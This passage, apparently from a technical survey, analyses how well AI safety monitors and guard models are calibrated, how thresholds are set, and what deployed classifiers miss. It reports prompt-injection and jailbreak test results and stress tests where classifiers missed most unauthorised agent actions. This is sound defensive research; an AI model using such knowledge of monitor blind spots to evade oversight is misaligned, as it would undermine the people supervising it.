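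Comparing a reply with a second run doesn't detect leaks reliably, because replies also vary for harmless reasons. When the monitors compared only the requested field, they detected 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they detected 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of the clean replies. The missing information is easier to get for a deletion, because the monitor can check whether a backup exists before it lets the command run.

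## Measuring and correcting the monitor's errors

Testers measure the errors in a monitor's danger estimates by having it score actions known to be harmful or harmless. They sort the actions into bins by estimate, then compare the average estimate in each bin with the share of actions in that bin that were harmful. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average estimate for each bin. If the monitor is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal show that the monitor was optimistic, because harm was more frequent than it estimated.

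### Calibration error and what it hides

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between the observed share and the estimate, weighted by the number of actions $n_b$ in each bin $b$ out of $N$ in total:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{observed share}_b-\text{average estimate}_b\big|$$

Suppose a monitor has scored 1,000 actions:

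| Danger estimate | Actions | Average estimate | Harmful actions | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 800 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 100 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 60 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.50 | 40 | 0.90 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The ECE is $0.8\times0+0.1\times0.12+0.06\times0.05+0.04\times0.05=0.017$, or 1.7%, which looks excellent. But with a threshold of 0.10, the monitor passes everything in the first two rows, including 28 of the 77 harmful actions (36%). Most of these misses come from the second row, which has little weight in the ECE because it holds only a tenth of the actions. If the testers use ten bins of equal width, a common choice, the first two rows merge and the second row's gap of 12 percentage points shrinks to 1.3 for the merged row.

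The first row's gap of zero could also hide a complete failure on a rare kind of action, as with the deletions in the earlier example. If that row's eight harmful actions are the only ones in the test that publish a password, the monitor missed them all. So testers need narrow bins around the threshold and a separate diagram for each kind of action that could do serious damage.

Other summaries are more sensitive to these problems. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses a version of ECE that weights every bin equally, which would give an error of 5.5% for the table above. It also uses a one-sided squared error that counts only overestimated rewards. The equivalent for a danger estimate would count only underestimates, and so measure optimism directly.

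Bins with few actions can make ECE too high. If three actions each have a true danger of 0.5 and the monitor correctly estimates 0.5 for each, the share that turn out to be dangerous can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the gap between that share and the estimate averages 0.25 by chance alone. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on how the testers choose the bins.

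Studies of guard models usually compute ECE from confidence, the probability the guard gives to its own verdict, and compare it with accuracy. Errors in the danger estimates can then cancel out. Suppose a guard estimates a 0.10 probability of harm for each of 100 actions, and 20 of them are harmful. It estimates 0.90 for each of another 100, and all of them are harmful. The guard has 90% confidence in all 200 verdicts and is right in 90% of them, so the ECE is zero even though the guard underestimated the danger in both groups.

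### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher danger estimate than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It is 0.91 for the table above. Dividing every estimate by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no estimate would then exceed 0.10 and the monitor would never intervene.

A calibrated monitor is just as useless if it can't rank actions by danger. A monitor that rates all 1,000 actions at 0.077 has an ECE of zero, because 77 of them are harmful, but it can't tell any two actions apart. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none), so lower is better. The constant monitor scores 0.071, while the one in the table scores 0.042.

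A monitor with a high AUROC can still detect very poorly at the threshold the builder needs. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026; not the Gao of the MICE experiments) examined probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In one test, an agent had just read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and most of them would cause far more false alarms than the builder can accept.

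On a different task, predicting refusals, Gao changed the training objective to concentrate on low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false alarms, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing the version with the higher AUROC would therefore have meant choosing the worse monitor. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

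### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging responses (MD-Judge). Error also varied widely between datasets. For example, WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

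Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. The Llama Guard models erred mainly by rating unsafe content as safe. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the family's three versions missed between 50% and 63% of the unsafe prompts and flagged at most 5% of the safe ones. One exception was a set of responses on which Llama Guard 3 flagged 35% of the safe ones and missed only 4% of the unsafe ones.

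Jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, made calibration worse. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on them but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret this, can't fully explain the error. If all of these prompts count as harmful, an F1 of 92.8% means WildGuard caught about 87% of them. A guard that was certain of every verdict would then have an ECE of only about 13%, so much of the error probably comes from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

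When guard models judge a response, the prompt also affects their verdict. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge a blank response, it assigned "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* tested this with real responses, attaching the same safe response first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. The rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, and 6 for LLaDA-Guard, the model that the paper introduces.

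LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if its label were "safe" and if its label were "unsafe", then compares the two instead of predicting a verdict directly. The table shows averages over several benchmarks.

| Guard | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9% | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8% | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
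| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3% | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1% | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8% | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard 8B ranked unsafe text above safe text better than any other guard, yet it has the highest ECE in this table. Log loss is greatest for confident errors. It is 2.3 when a guard gives the correct label a probability of 10%, and 6.9 when the probability is 0.1%. Llama Guard 4's high log loss therefore suggests that it sometimes gives a wrong verdict a probability close to 100%, which its ECE doesn't show.

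*Safety Reconstructed* also measures the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with over 90% confidence. The paper shows the values only in a chart, where Qwen3Guard's share is substantially higher than LLaDA-Guard's. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined another guard, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. Nearly all of its errors must therefore have over 90% confidence. Such scores also leave almost no room to move the threshold. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its detections.

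ECE figures from different studies aren't comparable. For WildGuard, Liu and colleagues report 19.8% on ToxicChat and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 8.0% and 20.6%. Different bins, input formats or definitions of confidence may explain the gaps. Builders should compare guards only within one study or, preferably, on their own data.

### Reward models and predictors of success

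Calibration varies just as widely among reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for an ordinary language model used as a judge, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two models trained to output a probability for each quality rating. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to be better calibrated, but not always.

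Process reward models are closer to an intervening monitor, because they estimate the chance that a half-finished solution will succeed. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they consistently overestimate this chance, and by more when a weaker model writes the solution or the problems are harder. A monitor with this weakness overestimates success most for the agents that fail most often. Anyone who replaces the agent has to measure the monitor's calibration again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

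### Temperature scaling and its relatives

The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides the log-odds of each estimate by a number $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac1T\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each of the monitor's estimates by a number $T$. With $T=2$, an estimate of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.19. The builder chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples that the monitor hasn't trained on. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which can correct a monitor that underestimates danger overall. Isotonic regression can fit any rising step function, but needs more data.

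None of these methods improves the ranking. Temperature scaling never moves an estimate across 0.5, so a guard with that threshold makes the same decisions as before. With a threshold of 0.10, the guard now blocks the action whose estimate rose from 0.05 to 0.19, but lowering the threshold for the original estimates to 0.012 would have had exactly the same effect. Recalibration helps if the threshold is calculated from how bad each kind of error would be. *Calibration Is Not Control* proves that recalibration cannot turn a prediction of failure into a prediction of whether intervening would help.

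Recalibration can greatly reduce ECE on data like those used for fitting. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, scaling by a single temperature reduced the fast guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8% for a reward model after Platt scaling, fitted on one half of a dataset and tested on the other. In *NEXUS* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the ECE of a monitor for tool-using agents from 8.5% to 1.3%, but the test had only 128 synthetic cases, about nine in each of 15 bins.

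Monitors can remain poorly calibrated even after recalibration. For probes that judge medical statements, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.1%. Platt scaling reduced it to 13.5%, but isotonic regression reduced it only to 23.4%, probably because the more flexible method overfitted a small sample. All but one of the 16 conditions stayed above 5%, the conventional limit for good calibration. However, in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), isotonic regression was the best correction for a monitor that predicted from camera images whether a simulated racing car would stay safe.

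Training can also reduce these errors. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but their ECE was still between 23% and 29%.

### Why a correction fitted on one dataset can fail on another

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all their other datasets. For Llama Guard, the ECE on XSTest itself fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but the average over the prompt datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. MD-Judge's average on responses got worse, rising from 11.4% to 14.5%. They then fitted new temperatures on just 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix, one of the test datasets:

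| ECE on WildGuardMix | Uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred examples from one source reduced the monitor's error more than 450 from another, but most of the error remained.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The builder gives the guard a blank input and treats any preference for one label as bias. To correct the estimate for a real prompt, the builder divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. WildGuard, for example, rates a blank prompt as 99.5% safe. If it rates a real prompt as 2% unsafe, dividing gives $0.02/0.005=4$ for "unsafe" and $0.98/0.995\approx0.98$ for "safe", and rescaling raises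 the "unsafe" estimate from 2% to 80%.

For the other five guards that judge prompts, this lowered the average ECE by between 0.2 and 2.9 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when no labelled data are available. For responses, it made most guards worse. But two of the seven prompt datasets contain only unsafe prompts, so any correction that pushes estimates towards "unsafe" scores well on them. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on one of these datasets, but rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where 87% of the prompts are safe. Llama Guard 3 also got worse on ToxicChat. Dangerous actions are even rarer in most deployments, so a builder should expect results more like those on ToxicChat.

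A change in the share of dangerous actions is enough to make a corrected estimate wrong. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on a test set in which half the actions are dangerous. An estimate of 0.90 then means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of actions are dangerous in use, the odds before looking at the action are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 9 to 99 and the probability of danger is about 8%. The builder can make this adjustment by hand, provided that dangerous actions look the same in use as in the test set, and safe actions do too.

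If the mix of situations changes instead, the builder can give more weight to the test examples that resemble the situations seen in use. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* points out that this works only if a given situation is equally dangerous in testing and in use, and the test data include every kind of situation that occurs in use. Neither method works for a new kind of attack, because the test data contain no examples of it.

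Training another model to estimate when a guard is wrong has the same difficulty. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained such models and tested them on 13 datasets left out of training. Their estimates were better calibrated than the assumption that the guard is always right, but even the best model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6%.

### How many dangerous cases a test needs

A builder who wants a very low miss rate needs a large number of dangerous test cases. If the true miss rate is $p$, a monitor catches all of $n$ independent dangerous actions with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

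$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a monitor catches all $n$ dangerous cases in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about $3/n$, where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. A perfect result on 100 cases therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses, or about 4,740 with one.

The monitor's true miss rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the monitor has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a miss. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. For comparison, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's classifier missed nine of 52 real cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate between about 9% and 30%.

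Collecting dangerous actions from ordinary use is rarely practical. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, testers would have to label about three million actions to find 3,000 of them. Testers can write the cases themselves, but then the bound applies only to dangerous actions like the ones they thought of.

The cases must also be independent. If the testers produce 3,000 commands by rewording 20 attacks, they have closer to 20 cases. Gao had this problem with false alarms, where the arithmetic is the same. To be 95% confident that a threshold causes fewer than 5% false alarms, a builder needs at least 59 independent safe cases. One benchmark had thousands of recorded agent steps, but the safe runs set aside for choosing the threshold came from only 23 task templates. That was too few even for a limit of 10%, so Gao set no threshold for that benchmark.

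The test with planted instructions had enough cases to calculate an upper bound of 8.9% on the false alarm rate at one threshold, but the rate in the final test was 18.7%. If both sets of cases had come from the same source, the chance of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%. The new tasks evidently differed from the ones used to set the threshold, and a larger sample would not have fixed that.

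### Proving that a safety critic never fails

For small systems with known equations of motion, a builder can replace sampling with a proof that covers every state. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, do this for a safety critic whose estimates are at most 0 for actions it considers safe. The function $h(s)$ is positive in a violation, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows from action $a$ in state $s$. The proof has to establish two conditions for every state and action with $\hat Q(s,a)\le0$:

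$$h(s)\le0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{a'}\hat Q\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\le0$$

The first condition is that the critic never accepts an action in a state that is already a violation. The second is that after any accepted action, there is another acceptable action. Together they keep the system safe forever, because each accepted action leads to a state that also has an acceptable action and is therefore safe. The critic's numbers only need to be on the correct side of zero, so a critic with large errors can meet both conditions.

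Li and colleagues check the conditions by having a solver search for a counterexample, an accepted action that breaks either condition. If the solver finds one, the critic trains on it and the search starts again. The critic is a neural network whose units each either pass a value on or output zero. When the solver can't determine in advance which a unit will do, it has to check both cases, and in the worst case each such unit doubles the number of combinations. A second network proposes the next acceptable action, so the solver doesn't have to find the minimum exactly.

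The search showed that after ordinary training, the critic still accepted some states inside the hazards in all four test systems, which included a simulated wheeled robot and a robot arm. Repeated correction can make the critic reject too many actions, because a critic that rejects every action satisfies both conditions. This happened with a standard network, whose verified safe set was empty in all four systems. Li and colleagues avoided it with a network that multiplies the outputs of two parts, one that takes in only the state and one that takes in both the state and the action. Its verified safe sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69, presumably as shares of the space they tested.

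The four systems had between three and six input variables, and the critic had 2,560 parameters. The text critic described earlier, with about 0.7 billion parameters, is more than 250,000 times as large. The proof also requires that $f$ be known exactly and contain no randomness. The monitor doesn't need $f$ when it runs, but its guarantee holds only if the equations used in the proof are accurate. A proof based on the car's normal motion therefore gives no guarantee in the slippery zone.

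### Shields computed from a known model

A shield allows randomness and doesn't need a learned critic at all. Its builder writes down a model that lists the possible states, the actions and the probability of each result, and a program computes how dangerous each action is. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the shield must prevent collisions. For each action, it computes the lowest probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. It allows an action if

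$$\delta\times\text{danger of the action}\ \le\ \text{danger of the safest action}$$

With $\delta=0.5$, the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk. If some action carries no risk, the agent may take only risk-free actions. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has at least one option.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. For a similar game, an earlier shield that computed the danger of every state in advance took about six hours to look ten steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues' shield computes the danger of only the states that the snakes could reach soon, and does so while the agent is on its way to the next crossing. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest of 200 trials, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Looking close to 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average, and minutes at worst.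 Each additional opponent also multiplies the number of states.

These numbers limit the method to settings where decisions are infrequent and the agent can wait for the computation to finish. The shield doesn't account for a danger just beyond the last computed step, so the agent can still reach a position where every action is dangerous. The model's probabilities also have to be right, including those for the opponent's actions. A coding agent's environment meets few of these requirements, so its builders have to rely on sampling for most kinds of harm.

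Within its limits, the shield worked well. A simple learning agent had no losses from collisions during training, and it won 96 of 100 games afterwards with the shield still active, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one. But in most experiments with a more complex type of agent, those trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than those that had never had one. This was true even when the shield penalised the agent for every blocked action, so Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training.

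## Setting the threshold and paying for false alarms

A danger estimate alone does not determine when the monitor should step in. That also depends on how bad the harm would be and how much an intervention costs. If $p$ is the probability of harm, $L$ the loss when it happens and $c$ the cost of an intervention, then letting the action through costs $pL$ on average and stepping in costs $c$. The monitor should therefore step in when

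$$p>\frac{c}{L}$$

If the harm would cause a loss of 1,000 and an intervention costs 1, the threshold for intervening is a 0.001 probability of harm. This assumes that intervening always prevents the harm and does none of its own.

The monitor in the earlier deletion example had a threshold of 0.10, which is right only if the harm is ten times as bad as an intervention. Most people would consider losing a week of notes worse than that. The table uses the same danger estimates but assigns each directory its own invented loss, with $c=1$.

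| Directory | Danger estimate | Loss if harm occurs | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `build/` | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | pass |
| `plan/` | 0.04 | 1,000 | 40 | block |
| `data/` | 0.35 | 20 | 7 | block |
| `~/` | 0.97 | 100,000 | 97,000 | block |

The monitor's estimate is as poor as before, but it no longer misses `plan/`. Blocking `data/` is still a false alarm. A monitor that covers many kinds of action needs a separate threshold for each kind, or a second estimate of how severe the harm would be.

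With a threshold of 0.001, the monitor's estimates have to be accurate at very small probabilities. If it underestimates danger by a factor of three, it passes every action with a true danger of up to 0.003, as if the builder had set the threshold three times too high. For example, it rates 10,000 actions with a true danger of 0.002 at about 0.0007 and passes them all. About 20 of them cause harm, for a total loss of 20,000, whereas stepping in every time would have meant a loss of 10,000. Overestimating danger by the same factor adds at most 0.67 of avoidable loss per action near the threshold, compared with up to 2 for underestimating it.

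This error is hard to find in a test. It changes each estimate by only about 0.001, so it barely affects the average calibration error. If 1,000 actions rated 0.001 have a true danger of 0.003, about three of them will cause harm, compared with one if the ratings were accurate. But there is a 20% chance that the tester will see at most one. With 10,000 such actions, the expected numbers are 30 if the true danger is 0.003 and 10 if the ratings are accurate, which are easy to tell apart.

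### Base rates

Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, so even a good monitor is wrong in most of its interventions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor blocks 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it blocks 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so 90 of its 1,089 interventions (about 8%) are right. For half of its interventions to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

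A monitor can be worth using even if only 8% of its interventions are correct. Suppose each correct intervention prevents 1,000 units of harm and every intervention causes 1 unit. Then 1,089 interventions cause 1,089 units of harm and prevent 90,000. If each intervention instead causes 100 units, because it stops a long job overnight, the total harm caused is 108,900 units, which is more than the monitor prevents.

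When a person must respond to each alarm, false alarms also make the real ones less useful. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. In the study with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### What deployed safeguards miss and block

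Claude Code's classifier decides in two stages. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags the action, the classifier reasons about the same input before deciding. The error rates given earlier are for both stages together. Anthropic also measured the fast filter alone, and added a test with 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
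|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Whether the reasoning stage is worthwhile depends on the costs. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions this stage avoids about 8,100 false alarms and adds about ten misses. It pays off as long as a miss costs less than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually costs the agent one retry, so for the deletion of a production database, the fast filter alone might be the better monitor. (With only 52 real cases, the break-even point is very rough.)

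In August 2026, Anthropic published results from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. At one customer, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, but that figure doesn't show how many blocks were justified.

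Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and tool results, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against Claude models with the classifier on, but this is weak evidence for the classifier because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about monitoring. With no review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% with the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

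Error rates depend heavily on which cases the testers choose. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which permitted and forbidden targets closely resembled each other. Claude Code's automatic review missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). Some of the missed actions were of types that never reach the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it.

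Safeguards for chatbots have lower false-alarm rates. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported in 2025 that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded Claude model and 4.4% of the time with classifiers in place. The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refuses 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system according to the United Nations University article *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts against the successor, no attack produced answers to all eight harmful test questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. This result does not rule out attacks that worked on some of the questions.

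This system also has two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a probe requiring little computation reads the model's internal activations in every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. According to UNU, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, so the stronger classifier clears about 99% of what it receives. The system's builders can set the probe's threshold low because a false alarm there uses only a little extra computation. The whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

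### Graded responses

A monitor can also do more than pass or block an action. DreamGuard, for example, can hold the action, which interrupts the run for a cautious check when the evidence is weak or has built up over several steps.

Holds are useful because they cause little loss. Suppose the harm is a loss of 1,000, a block causes a loss of 50 and always prevents the harm, and a hold causes a loss of 1 and prevents 90% of the harm. A monitor that can only pass or block should block above a danger of 0.05. If it can also hold actions, it should hold those between about 0.001 and 0.49 and block only those above. It then checks many moderately dangerous actions that it would otherwise have passed.

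That calculation depends on how good the check is. If a hold means asking a tired user who catches 14% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's study, holding is the best response only when the estimated probability of danger is between about 0.007 and 0.057.

Lin and colleagues also tried DreamGuard on a live agent based on GPT-5.1. DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 73% while preserving 90% of the agent's usefulness, the best combination among the guardrails they compared.

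### Calibrating a threshold on held-out runs

If a monitor's scores are not reliable probabilities, the builder can't use $c/L$ as the threshold. The builder can instead use conformal calibration, which picks a threshold that limits the rate of one kind of error, whatever the scores mean.

Lin and colleagues set both of DreamGuard's thresholds this way, with a stricter limit on false alarms for blocks than for holds. They take $n$ safe runs that the monitor has not trained on and record the highest score in each. They sort these maxima and use the one in position

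$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of safe runs with a false alarm. With 99 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. A new safe run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of ending up above the threshold. Because the method uses each run's highest score, the limit applies to whole runs and doesn't grow with their length.

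The method needs at least 19 safe runs for a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, while Gao's stricter standard requires 59. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. With 19 runs, the threshold has a 38% chance of producing an actual false-alarm rate above 5%.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the new run and the calibration runs were equally likely to have occurred in any order. A change of task breaks this, which is why DreamGuard's false-alarm rate could rise from 3.7% on the calibration benchmark to 29.4% on AgentDojo. Even the 3.7% is uncertain. It is probably one run out of 27, since all the false-alarm rates that Lin and colleagues report for that benchmark are multiples of 1/27, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. Because the calibration used only safe runs, it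 also set no limit on misses. On the three benchmarks not used for calibration, DreamGuard missed 23% to 26% of the unsafe runs.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use the same method to correct a safety critic's optimism. Their critic $\hat V(s)$ estimates how far the system will stay from failure if the backup policy takes over in state $s$, so high values mean safety. They took 10,000 states, each from a separate simulated run, and let the backup policy continue from each one to find the value $V^*(s)$ that it really achieved. The error is $\max(0,\hat V-V^*)$, which counts only overestimates of safety. If $q$ is the conformal threshold for these errors, the monitor steps in when

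$$\hat V(\text{predicted next state})-q\le 0$$

For a new state of the same kind, the backup's real value is at least $\hat V-q$ with probability $1-\alpha$. But raising the margin from 0 to $q$ makes the monitor step in earlier, so the system visits different states from those in the calibration data. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this can break the guarantee.

They tested five critics on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake another car despite oncoming traffic. The critics differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows the results with $\alpha=0.06$.

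| Critic | Margin $q$ | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| No monitor | – | 23 |

Wider margins didn't make up for poor critics, since the critics with the largest margins had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues attribute critic 2's violations to its caution, which made its backup policy take over so early that it had to drive in situations it had not trained for. Another possible reason is that the critic with the largest errors had also learned the worst backup policy.

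They also combined all five critics into one monitor, which steps in only if every critic's corrected value is too low, and then follows the backup policy of the critic with the highest value. It had two violations in 50 runs when it reselected the critic at every step, and three when it kept its first selection. That is close to the best single critic's result, and the builder doesn't have to know in advance which critic is best.

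Tabbara and colleagues test the finished system to get a guarantee that holds despite the change in visited states. They run it $N$ times from randomly drawn starting points and count the number $k$ of runs with a violation. The probability that a new run is safe follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. Two violations in 50 runs give a 95% lower bound of about 88% on this probability. The guarantee doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy, but it covers only the tested threshold and starting conditions, so changing either requires a new set of runs.

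### Betting on accumulated evidence

A single warning is often too weak to justify stopping a long run. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold on the evidence that accumulates over the run. Its monitor stops coding agents that are likely to fail, so the harm it limits is wasted computation. At each step, a set of learned rules either gives a warning or doesn't. A simple rule might give a warning if the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. Successful runs also produce warnings, so the monitor should stop a run only when there have been too many.

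It does this by placing an imaginary bet that warnings will be more frequent than a reference rate $p_0$. Its wealth starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}}$$

where $X_t$ is 1 if there is a warning and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the probability of a warning never exceeds $p_0$, this factor averages at most 1. The monitor then can't expect to gain from betting, and the chance that its wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The monitor stops the run when that happens.

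In the experiment, $p_0$ was 0.78, $\lambda$ was about 0.33 and $\alpha$ was 0.01. A warning therefore raises the wealth by 6.5%, and a step without one lowers it by 23%. Even if every step produces a warning, the wealth takes 73 steps to reach 100. Such a monitor is far too slow to prevent a harmful deletion, but it suits runs of several hundred steps that fail gradually.

Chen and colleagues prove limits on both false alarms and misses for the next run, given the particular runs used for training. Their proof doesn't require a separate calibration set, but it assumes that future successful runs are exchangeable with past successful ones, and likewise for failed runs. It also assumes that removing one training run usually changes the monitor's behaviour only slightly. The limit on false alarms adds the risk from betting to the risk that the learned rules misjudge a new run. When choosing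 the rules, Chen and colleagues ignored the 10% of successful training runs with the most warnings, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The monitor's rules were trained on 180 runs of a small coding agent, Ministral 3 8B, and tested on 120 others, of which 98 had failed and 22 had succeeded. The monitor stopped 29 of the failed runs (29.6%) and three of the successful ones (13.6%), and saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). The success rate was 18.3% across all the test runs and 21.6% among those the monitor let continue. But because most of the runs had failed, stopping 32 at random would hit three or fewer successful ones about 10% of the time, so the test is only weak evidence that the monitor can tell failing runs from successful ones.

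### Moving the threshold after each error

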